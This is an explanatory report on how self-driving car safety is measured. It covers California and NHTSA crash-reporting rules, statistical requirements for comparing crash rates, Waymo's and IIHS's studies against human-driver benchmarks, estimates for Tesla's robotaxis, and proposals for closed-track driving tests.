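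A system failure is narrower than a disengagement. A company reports a takeover only if the person at the wheel was responding to a malfunction that kept the software from driving reliably. This removes much of the difference between cautious and bold test drivers, but the company still has to judge what counts as a malfunction. If a test driver brakes because the car seems not to have noticed a cyclist, the company can call that a software failure, or it can decide that the software was working and the driver was just being careful. Companies must report failures even if their simulations predict that nothing bad would have happened, and the DMV can ask for sensor data from the 30 seconds before a failure. Even so, a company that reports doubtful cases as failures will look worse than one that leaves them out.

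An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops in a live traffic lane and cannot continue until somebody retrieves it or drives it, either on the spot or remotely. The company must report where and for how long the car stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks, and whether other cars from its fleet were stuck within 50 metres. The DMV previously learned of these stops from social media and the news. The immobilisation count is probably the best of the new measures for comparing driverless taxis, since a stranded car is hard to hide and the DMV can divide the count by miles driven.

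However, the definition does not cover a car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes and then drives off by itself, no matter how much trouble it causes. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The California State Assembly paper adds that the cars eventually finished their trips.

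It is unclear whether a stuck car counts as an immobilisation if it needs only remote advice. The definition covers cars that need a remote driver, but the list of ways to clear a stuck car also includes a command from a remote assistant, who advises the software without driving. A company could reduce its count by relying on advice and reading the definition narrowly. Some immobilisations are not the software's fault, as when activists stopped robotaxis in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

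Hard braking has the most exact definition. A company must report any braking by the automated system that slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h), with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared (about half the acceleration of gravity) for at least half a second. The requirement covers public roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. A car braking just above that deceleration loses only about 2.5 metres per second in half a second, so it must brake slightly longer for the event to count.

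This measure exists because rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to a study cited in the Assembly's paper. Braking for no reason makes such crashes more likely, but the count also includes justified hard braking, such as braking for a child. Companies must report what the software identified as the reason for braking, and one option is "no recognized object", so an analyst could count those events separately. But the analyst could not calculate how often they happen per mile, because the mileage reports do not show how much driving took place on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more.

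A company could also easily avoid reports by programming its cars never to brake harder than 4.9 metres per second squared. From 45 mph, a car would then need about 41 metres to stop, compared with 25 metres at 8 metres per second squared. Companies have a reason to want a low count because they must submit 12 months of braking events when they apply for a deployment permit. If the DMV rewarded low counts, it could reward cars that fail to brake hard when someone is in the way.

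Unlike the other new measures, police notices come from an outside witness. An officer who sees an automated car break a traffic law can issue a notice, which the company must forward to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. If the officer has not stopped the car, the officer must also send the DMV a copy. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car or hands it to a company representative, and the DMV depends on the company to pass it on. The notice carries no set penalty. The number of notices also depends on where police patrol and how keen they are to ticket robotaxis, which weakens it as a basis for ranking.

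There are also few commercial fleets to rank. In June 2026 the Assembly's paper reported that 36 companies had permits to test with a driver and six had permits to test without one. It named Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit, though elsewhere it says one or two companies have them.

The DMV can also use what it learns more immediately, to limit a fleet's size, hours or roads. Previously, it had no formal option between doing nothing and suspending or revoking a company's permit. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo's robotaxis had been driving through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

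### The federal crash order

California now requires companies to give the DMV a copy of the full crash report that they file under NHTSA's Standing General Order. They must keep reporting crashes to the DMV even if NHTSA withdraws the order.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to crashes on public roads in which automated driving or driver assistance was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact. Companies must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag inflates in any of the vehicles. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needs towing.

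Companies must report milder crashes once a month, but only for automated driving systems. The requirement covers crashes that probably caused more than $1,000 of damage, and less damaging ones if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

These thresholds make the totals hard to compare. A crash that does $500 of damage goes into the database if a robotaxi bumps a parked car, but not if another driver bumps the robotaxi. Driverless cars carry expensive sensors, so even a light knock can do more than $1,000 of damage, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety [IIHS], 2026). A developer with cheaper sensors could therefore have fewer reportable crashes than a rival whose cars other drivers hit just as often. The rules are looser still for driver assistance, where a crash that ends with a tow truck but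 no airbag deployment, hospital visit or vulnerable road user does not count.

NHTSA introduced several of these limits in the amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025. Until then, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, and they had to report tow-aways involving driver assistance and every crash of an automated driving system, however small. NHTSA explains in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although the agency often did not follow up for several days. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) objected that the new version dropped some reports and did little about companies that failed to report. A fall in the number of reports after June 2025 may reflect the new rules rather than better driving.

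Some entries are only allegations, because a company must report a crash once it has "notice" of it, which means hearing about it from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. This rule suits a system meant to give early warning. But a company cannot report a crash it never hears about, so it can keep its count low by collecting less information. Fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day discourage companies from hiding crashes they know about, but do not require them to install equipment that would detect more.

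Some crashes appear more than once in the data. NHTSA warns on its data page that the developer, the carmaker and the operator could each report the same crash, sometimes with different details. IIHS removed hundreds of duplicate records from the 2021 to 2024 data. Since the 2025 amendment, one report is enough unless another company has materially different information. This should reduce duplicates, but analysts still have to check for them.

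The missing mileage is a bigger problem because cleaning the data cannot supply it. Among the crashes left after cleaning, IIHS judged 89 of Waymo's, 50 of Cruise's and 10 of Zoox's serious enough for a typical driver to report to the police. Zoox had the fewest of these crashes, but it might have the highest crash rate. IIHS could not calculate rates for Cruise or Zoox because only Waymo's mileage was available.

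NHTSA refused to add mileage in 2026, when it sought permission to continue collecting the reports for another three years. It received 14 comments, most of which supported the order but proposed changes, including new definitions of "crash" and "notice". In *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, Marsh (2026), who runs a company called Robo Shepherd, complained that "crash" covers many events that manufacturers cannot influence and asked for standard definitions and metrics. NHTSA left the order unchanged, saying that most of the proposals went beyond what it intended for a renewal.

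The agency expects about 5,425 crash reports a year on automated driving systems, up from the 927 that companies filed in the 12 months before the Assembly's June hearing. Without mileage data, readers couldn't tell whether a rise of that size meant more crashes per mile or just more driving.

### Proposals for better data

The simplest fix is to make companies report mileage as well as crashes. IIHS president David Harkey says the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". NHTSA treats the order as a warning system for defects, but mileage would help there too, because five similar crashes in 100,000 miles suggest a more urgent problem than five in 50 million.

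Companies may object that mileage reports would show rivals the size and growth of their fleets. Waymo discloses its mileage anyway, and any company that wants to operate in California must now report its mileage to the DMV. Privacy is a better objection where customers own the cars, since detailed records could show where people have been. California therefore lets manufacturers of privately owned automated cars report total miles without identifying individual vehicles, and NHTSA could do the same.

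Companies that drive on different streets can be compared only if they report their miles by road type and speed limit as well as in total. Tesla's European file has a similar breakdown by class of road.

Companies also need a common scale for reporting injuries. On the federal form, they report the highest severity that anyone alleges, not a medical finding. American police commonly use a five-grade scale called KABCO, which runs from no apparent injury to death, and trauma researchers use the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades each injury by its threat to life. If companies used the police grade wherever a police report existed, analysts could compare their injuries with those in ordinary crashes. A company may not learn for weeks how badly people in the other car were hurt, but NHTSA already requires updates when new information changes the reported severity of a serious crash.

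The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, the developers' trade group, has proposed a national repository of safety data. With one set of definitions, companies would not have to file differently in each state. The repository would also cover driving outside California, where that state's rules don't apply. Since 2021, companies have reported 435 crashes in Arizona and 237 in Texas, compared with 1,352 in California. The repository would be no better than the AV TEST website for helping outsiders compare companies if contributions were voluntary or if the operator published only industry totals.

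A more ambitious idea is to continuously monitor how cars drive instead of waiting for crashes. A focus group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology, set out this approach in *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022). The group wanted a method that would work in any country and with any developer's software. Regulators, insurers or the companies themselves could use it, and each would choose its own pass mark.

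The report describes three demonstration projects. In the Singapore project, a small electric car fitted with sensors drove on a test track and on public roads. The method sorts each encounter with another road user by type, such as following a car or passing a parked one, and grades the risk with a measure suited to that type. For a car ahead, the measure might be the time to collision at current speeds, which is two seconds if the gap is 20 metres and closing at 10 metres per second. The method then combines the risks from all nearby road users and calculates what share of the drive the car spent at each level of risk.

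This could yield results much sooner than crash counts, because close calls are far more common than crashes. The same measures apply to human drivers, and the Dutch project in the report builds on software for assessing learner drivers. But the thresholds depend on judgement, and someone would have to show that companies whose cars have risky moments more often also injure more people. A developer could also tune its software to stay just inside a threshold, as with hard braking.

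Another difficulty is that the Singapore method relies on what the car's own sensors detect. If they miss a pedestrian, the log will show no close call, so a car with poor sensors could score better than one that detects everybody. The third project, in London, adds independent roadside sensors that can catch such errors, but only on the streets where they are installed.

The ITU published its proposal for information only, with no binding provisions. Neither NHTSA's order nor California's 2026 rules require the kind of continuous scoring it describes. California's hard-braking reports come closest, but they cover only hard braking on faster roads by cars still in testing.

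## Crash rates per mile

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rate per mile and compare it with the rate for human drivers in the same cities. The strength of the comparison depends on how many miles it covers and how the researchers estimate the human rate.

### How many miles are enough

Deaths matter most, but they are so rare that a fleet must drive enormous distances before anyone can measure its death rate. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its death rate was no higher.

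Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of getting through that mile without a death is 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles is (1 − F)^n. The evaluator picks a confidence level C, usually 95%, and asks for a run so long that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would complete it without a death only 5% of the time:

(1 − F)^n = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F). When F is very small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so the formula becomes:

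n = −ln(1 − C) / F

For C = 0.95, the numerator is 3.00 and F is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the result is about 275 million miles. Human drivers would have had three deaths on average over that distance. The same formula gives 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, because both are far more common than deaths.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that ten thousand cars could do it in about six weeks. Waymo's fleet drove about 100 million driverless miles in the first half of 2026.

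The 275 million miles are a minimum, because the formula works only if nobody dies in a crash involving the fleet, regardless of fault. A realistic fleet will eventually be involved in a fatal crash, and the evaluator must then estimate its death rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would need more than 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving it. Driving that far would take over 50 years at Waymo's recent pace. If the fleet's death rate were only 5% lower, it would need 215 billion miles. Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, and after driving 170.7 million miles, it said that this was too few to judge one.

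### Telling two developers apart

Comparing the crash rates of two self-driving car companies requires more miles of data than comparing one company with human drivers. Human crash rates are calculated from billions of miles, so nearly all the uncertainty in that comparison comes from the company's rate, whereas both rates are uncertain when two companies are compared.

Suppose one company's true rate is 1.28 crashes per million miles, the rate IIHS measured for Waymo, and a rival's is 1.00. Each drives n million miles. If crashes happen independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. The variance of each measured rate is then the true rate divided by n, and the variance of the difference between the two measured rates is (1.28 + 1.00) / n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the difference.

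The evaluator also has to choose how often the test may be wrong. A 5% significance level means that two equally safe companies would appear different only one time in 20, which requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors. Power of 80% means that the test would detect a real gap of this size four times in five, which adds another 0.842. The true gap of 0.28 must therefore be 2.802 standard errors wide:

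0.28 = 2.802 × √(2.28 / n)

n = 2.802² × 2.28 / 0.28² = 228

Each company would need to drive about 228 million miles, by which time the first would have had about 292 crashes and the second about 228. If one company had already driven 271 million miles, as Waymo had by June 2026, the other would still need 190 million.

A larger gap is much easier to detect. If the rival had half as many crashes, 37 million miles each would be enough. Rarer crashes require more driving, and each company would need about 2.4 billion miles to tell 0.02 serious-injury crashes per million miles from 0.01. All these figures apply only if both companies drive in the same conditions and count crashes the same way.

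### What a software update does to old miles

The calculation also assumes that each company's crash rate stays constant, but developers keep changing their software. At Waymo's pace in early 2026, a fleet would take almost 14 months to drive 228 million miles. An evaluator who restarted the count with every new release might never finish the test, but keeping the old miles could hide a problem. Suppose a fleet has driven 200 million miles at one crash per million miles, and an update then doubles the rate. After another 20 million miles, the overall average will have risen by only 9%.

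Waymo combines the data from all its software releases. It argues that dividing the miles by release would leave too few in each group, and that recent driving dominates the total because the fleet has grown quickly. It also notes that researchers who study automatic braking often combine several manufacturers' systems. Combining releases is reasonable for measuring the overall effect of Waymo's service so far, but it is less informative about the software now on the road.

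Subtracting one set of Waymo's totals from the next partly separates new miles from old. Waymo's cars had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles through December 2025 and 0.67 through June 2026, so the miles added between the two totals had a rate of about 0.60. The added miles also include Atlanta, which the earlier total left out. Secondary crashes are those that follow an earlier collision, and Waymo counted 11 with injuries in the first 170.7 million miles and 12 in the next 100.6 million. That rate nearly doubled, but with so few crashes, the increase could easily be chance.

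### Building a human benchmark

A human benchmark starts with police records, because they cover whole cities and anyone can check them. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used such records in *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis* to calculate human crash rates for places where driverless taxis operate. Waymo now uses an updated version of those rates.

To compare an automated fleet with human drivers, researchers have to calculate both crash rates the same way. The fleet's rate is the number of its vehicles that crash divided by the miles they drive. Government summaries often give the number of crashes instead, and most crashes involve more than one vehicle. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Nationally, in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3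 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure makes human drivers look over 40% safer than they are.

A fair comparison must also match roads and vehicles. Waymo's benchmark covers passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where Waymo operates. Within each county, it gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. For example, if a city has six crashes per million miles downtown and two elsewhere, and its residents do a quarter of their driving downtown, their average is 3.0. A taxi service that does 60% of its driving downtown should be compared with a rate of 4.4.

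This adjustment can work in either direction. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes an automated fleet in San Francisco that was first tested in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After its commercial launch, the fleet moved towards busier streets, where the human crash rate was more than 30% above the average.

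Researchers then have to allow for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 corrects for this and raises the rate by almost half. Waymo makes this correction for injury crashes but not for serious injuries or airbag deployments. Without it, Waymo's latest reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. But the correction is a national average, and reporting may differ from city to city.

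Some mismatches between robotaxi and human crash rates remain because nobody has the human mileage data needed to correct them. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but the mileage data that Waymo uses are annual averages and can't be split by hour. Nobody knows how many miles drunk drivers cover either, so researchers cannot calculate a crash rate for sober drivers. The usual benchmark is therefore everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Researchers can use it to assess whether replacing typical traffic with robotaxis would reduce crashes, but not whether a robotaxi drives as well as a careful person.

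### The RAVE checklist

Researchers who make these choices differently can reach opposite results from the same crashes. In January 2024, a group of specialists met in Washington to agree on good practice. The resulting *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), short for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation, gives 15 recommendations for studies that compare automated fleets with a benchmark.

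The most important recommendation is to make the crashes and the exposure comparable. Where bias remains, researchers should test how much it matters or choose the assumption that makes the automated system look worse. They should measure the uncertainty, describe the deployment, and document their steps so someone with the same data can repeat them. They should be careful about using minor crashes to draw conclusions about severe ones, since the two often have different causes.

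The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, the measure Tesla uses. Suppose one system goes a million miles between crashes and its benchmark 750,000, while another goes 500,000 and its benchmark 250,000. Both are ahead by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

The checklist is voluntary and sets no limit on how much mismatch is acceptable. Its authors include employees of Waymo, Cruise, IIHS and the reinsurer Swiss Re, so some of the people who wrote it also produce the studies. Their involvement brings practical knowledge and broad support but does little to guarantee independence. Waymo says the checklist is becoming an international standard.

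### The IIHS study

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the most thorough outside study of Waymo so far. It compares the crash reports that companies sent to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024 with police records from Arizona, California and Texas. Human mileage came from the Federal Highway Administration, and Waymo's came from Waymo. Two people from IIHS worked on both this study and the checklist.

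The 1,692 federal records described only 977 separate incidents. The researchers dropped 239 of these because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving it, or nothing had happened that most people would call a crash, such as a parking-gate arm touching the car. They also dropped two that had no usable description, which left 736.

Most of the 736 crashes were still too minor to appear in police records. The researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no famous name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the other cases by discussion. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. They kept the maybes, which made the automated cars look worse. Of the remaining 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo, and 64 of those happened with no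 human driver in the car.

Waymo's cars drove almost 50 million driverless miles in the period and had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
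|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| Total | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Austin's figure is based on only two crashes, so it is too imprecise to be of much use. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. Waymo drove more than half of its miles in Phoenix, but its rate would still have been 67% lower than human drivers' if they had divided their miles among the four cities in the same way.

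The San Francisco and Phoenix comparisons have problems with opposite effects. Waymo drove mostly within San Francisco, while the human figures cover a wider area that includes Oakland. City streets probably have more crashes than the surrounding region, so the 35% may understate Waymo's advantage. In Arizona, police record crashes with as little as $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in the other two states, which raises the human rate in Phoenix. The recorded human mileage in Phoenix also fell by almost a fifth in 2024, possibly because of a data error. Teoh and colleagues tested the effect of these mileage changes and found that they did not alter the conclusions.

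The results for individual types of crash are less certain. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, based on two such crashes. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, but the data are also consistent with no difference. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, based on three crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate.

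Injury crashes were 81% less common, but about half of Waymo's cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Having fewer people at risk is a benefit if the trips replace others, but it is not a sign of better driving. The benefit disappears if empty robotaxis add enough traffic to cause more crashes overall.

The study's main weakness is that it depends on judgement. Companies had redacted part of nearly every description, and some descriptions were missing. As a partial check, the federal data record police involvement in 68% of the crashes coded yes, 42% of those coded maybe and 16% of the rest, which suggests that the coding was sensible.

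Still, the result depends heavily on the cut-off. After cleaning, the data contained 372 incidents involving Waymo's cars with no human driver. Counting all of them gives 7.4 incidents per million miles, 83% above the human rate, while counting only the 25 that the researchers were sure about gives 0.5, or 88% below it. The higher figure is unfair because it includes scrapes that human drivers would never report, but anyone who wants to make robotaxis look dangerous can get it from the same database.

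### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's researchers avoid much of this judgement by focusing on injuries and airbag deployments, which the federal reports record directly. Their first large comparison, at 7.1 million driverless miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported ones, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). A second, at 56.7 million miles, found 79% fewer injury crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). It also found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Both studies passed peer review.

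By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reported about 183 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,024 predicted by the benchmark for human drivers. Crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle were also 82% below the benchmark, and those with a serious injury or a death were 95% below it, at about three instead of 58.

Waymo says its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, so empty seats should not affect the count of airbag crashes. Airbag and injury crashes fell by the same proportion, so empty seats probably explain only a small part of the reduction in injury crashes.

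The human benchmark deserves more scrutiny, especially in San Francisco. IIHS and Waymo both published human injury-crash rates for four cities. IIHS did not correct for unreported crashes, so the middle column below includes that correction.

| City | IIHS's human rate, per million miles | With unreported crashes added | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
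| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The two sources' benchmarks are close for Phoenix and Los Angeles, which is reassuring because they used different methods. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than three times as high as IIHS's, probably mostly because Waymo compares its cars with drivers on the city's busiest streets, while IIHS used the whole urban area. Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco is 90% below its own benchmark but only 64% below the corrected IIHS figure.

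Waymo's choice better matches where its cars drive, and the company publishes mileage and crash counts for small map areas so that others can repeat the adjustment. The benchmark estimates how often typical drivers would crash in the same neighbourhoods. Quartz (2026) described it as a comparison with people "traveling identical routes", but nobody has a record of human crashes on Waymo's exact routes.

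### What insurance claims add

Insurance records don't depend on what people tell the police. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to study third-party liability claims, which people make against a driver they hold responsible for damage or injury. They compared claims involving Waymo's cars with claims against human drivers, matched by zip code.

In the first study, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims per mile than human drivers and no injury claims. In the second, which covered 25.3 million miles, it had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims per mile.

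The second study also tested the objection that robotaxis are newer than the cars they are compared with. It compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than the average car. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. The newer human-driven cars had about 15% fewer property-damage claims and about 20% fewer injury claims than the general population, which accounts for only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

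Insurance claims mostly leave out crashes that were clearly another driver's fault, so they are a better guide to how often Waymo causes harm than to how often its passengers are in a crash. Claims also depend on whether people decide to seek money, and people may decide differently when the other side is a large company. Waymo staff helped write both studies. The results still strengthen the case, because claims have different weaknesses from police reports and support the same conclusion.

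### Disputes over method

Other researchers have reached less favorable conclusions. In 2023 the engineer Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, used the federal reports to argue that robotaxis crashed more often than human drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo and Cruise with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, using mileage the companies had reported to California's Public Utilities Commission. Crash rates for its groups ranged from about 14 to 64 per million miles, at least ten times the 1.28 that IIHS later found for Waymo.

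Waymo generally responds that such comparisons mix different definitions. Automated fleets had to report almost any contact, while human drivers report perhaps half of their crashes. A comparison may also match a count of crashed vehicles with a count of crashes, or a dense city with a national average. These objections are well founded, and the IIHS data show how much the definition alone can change the result.

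The critics have a stronger point about which human drivers to compare robotaxis with. Taxi drivers work long hours on busy streets and are usually sober, so professional drivers may be a fairer standard than the whole population. Waymo agrees that this comparison would be informative, but says there are no public data on such drivers covering a wide range of crash types. The 2024 study did find some data for San Francisco, in Uber's reports to the state and a dataset that Cruise had published, but these sources count crashes in ways that are hard to match with police records.

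That study also found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often than Waymo's, which came close to ranking the two developers. But Waymo had driven only about one million driverless miles and Cruise about three-quarters of a million. Each would have needed almost nine million miles to distinguish a rate of 60 crashes per million miles from a rate of 50.

### Estimating Tesla's robotaxi rate

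Outsiders who want to compare Tesla's robotaxis with Waymo's have to estimate Tesla's mileage from charts that the company publishes. Fortune's estimate of 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles in Austin works out to 17.5 crashes per million miles. Even if the mileage is right, chance alone means that the true rate could be anywhere from 10 to 29. The estimated rate would be 23 if the mileage was 600,000, or 14 if it was a million.

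The nearest equivalent for Waymo is 7.4 incidents per million driverless miles, a figure IIHS calculated after removing about a quarter of the incidents from the data. Tesla's rate looks more than twice as high, even though federal reporting rules had loosened by the time its robotaxis started, so it had fewer minor crashes to report. Nobody has cleaned Tesla's data in the same way, but removing a quarter of its crashes would still leave its rate at about 13.

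A comparison with human drivers is even less certain. IIHS judged that police would probably learn of 18% of Waymo's incidents and 35% of Cruise's. If Tesla's share were in that range, two to five of its 14 crashes would be serious enough to include in the comparison, or roughly 3 to 6 per million miles, compared with 3.5 for human drivers in Austin. Tesla's share may well be higher, because the newer rules leave out some of the mildest contacts.

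These estimates suggest that Tesla's early robotaxis had more reportable crashes per mile than Waymo's. They don't show that Tesla's cars injured more people, or that its software was to blame. Company safety monitors rode in many of the cars and could step in, so the crash rate doesn't measure the performance of the software alone.

### Why the rates do not rank developers

The main obstacle is still that Waymo's rivals do not publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate, so it can cover every company that files federal reports.

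A fleet's mix of crashes can show which types it tends to have, but not whether it is safer than another fleet. Front-to-rear crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about 17% in its human benchmark, yet Waymo has 48% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. Their share is large because Waymo's rates for other types, especially crashes at intersections, are much further below the human rates.

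Another method, called induced exposure, uses one type of crash as a substitute for mileage. Researchers pick a type that the technology should not affect, such as being hit from behind, and assume that a fleet with twice as many of these crashes has driven twice as far. They have used the method to study automatic emergency braking, but a later and larger analysis based on actual mileage found that cars with this feature may be hit from behind slightly less often, which casts doubt on the method even there. Automated driving is a harder case because the system controls everything the car does, including how suddenly it stops. Cars that brake without reason would be hit from behind more often, so the method would overestimate their mileage and underestimate their other crash rates. For this reason, Scanlon and colleagues consider the method a poor fit for automated driving.

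Even crash rates per mile don't allow a simple ranking of companies by how much they outperform human drivers. Waymo's advantage in San Francisco is 90% or 64%, depending on the human benchmark, so a rival that reported 80% in another city could rank above or below it. Lin and colleagues consider studies that account for mileage stronger evidence than incident counts, but they warn that the results still depend on how researchers build the benchmark and where the cars drive.

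Developers could be compared directly without a human benchmark. The comparison would need matching streets and crash definitions, as well as mileage broken down by time and software version. Waymo already publishes its mileage by small areas of the map, and a rival could do the same. The rival would also need to drive something like 190 million miles before a difference of about a fifth in police-reportable crashes could be detected.

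## Driving tests on a closed track

On a closed track, evaluators can stage the same dangerous situation for every company's car, repeat it, and find out within weeks which cars crash, without waiting for them to drive millions of miles. New human drivers must pass a driving test before they drive alone, and researchers have been trying to design an equivalent for self-driving cars.

Rival developers have run their cars on the same course before. In November 2007 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held its Urban Challenge at a disused air force base in Victorville, California. Driverless cars from 11 teams had to cover about 60 miles in under six hours while obeying California traffic law. They shared the streets with one another and with dozens of cars driven by people. Six teams finished. Carnegie Mellon University won the $2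 million first prize, and Stanford University's car was about 20 minutes slower.

DARPA gave every team the same digital map of the roads and revealed the places to visit only minutes before the start, so nobody could rehearse the route. But the final took place only once, and the cars met different traffic at different moments. The MIT and Cornell cars collided at low speed, and both still finished. One race could show which cars could complete the course that day, but a 20-minute gap between two finishers is little evidence of which was safer.

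### From a race to a driver's test

The most developed American proposal comes from Mcity, a mock town at the University of Michigan with its own traffic lights and roundabouts. Ten months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, Mcity's director proposed a voluntary standard test that a car would take before it went on public roads. *Mcity ABC Test* (Peng, 2019) divides the test into three parts, one for each letter of "ABC".

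"A" stands for accelerated evaluation, which covers following a car, changing lanes and turning left. These three situations account for seven of the ten most common kinds of crash between vehicles. The testers start with recordings of ordinary drivers and increase the frequency of risky behaviour, so the car encounters in an afternoon situations that might otherwise take years to arise. "B" stands for behaviour competence, a broad set of everyday driving skills. Mcity's researchers and partner companies compiled 50 scenarios from existing lists, then kept the 35 that matched major crash types and would fit on the track. Only 16 of those applied to a slow shuttle on a fixed route. "C" stands for corner cases, which are at the edge of what a car can handle, such as a pedestrian running out from behind an obstruction while the car is at its top speed.

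Peng left simulation out of the test because developers use incompatible software and guard it closely. The proposal was still a concept that needed funding, and it set no pass mark.

Henry Liu, who now leads Mcity, took the idea further in October 2024 by asking the federal government to develop a national test that self-driving cars would have to pass. *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans* (Krisher, 2024) gives his examples of what it should check: turning left without a green arrow, halting at a stop sign, and yielding to a small pedestrian. Elon Musk has long complained that regulation holds back innovation. Liu replied that a company confident enough to deploy its cars on a large scale should find a basic test "small cake", and that passing it would reduce resistance from cities. This is a good answer to Musk's complaint, but it also means that the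 test would mostly screen out bad systems, since a test that every serious developer passes easily cannot rank them.

### How the Behavioral Competency Test works

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes in detail a Behavioral Competency Test for driverless systems. A companion test, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic. Both are black-box tests, which observe only the car's behavior and not its software.

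The testers start with a library of driving skills and select the ones the car needs in its operating domain. They chose 14 for daytime city driving in dry weather at up to 30 mph. These skills cover the types of collision that made up 63% of reported crashes in the county around Ann Arbor in 2021. A car that passed would not necessarily avoid 63% of crashes, because each type can happen in many ways that the test doesn't include.

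Next, they reduce each skill to a few numbers. For a cut-in by another car, for example, these are the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to move sideways. The other car then holds its speed and does not react to the tested car. To find realistic values, the researchers extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public dataset of recorded traffic.

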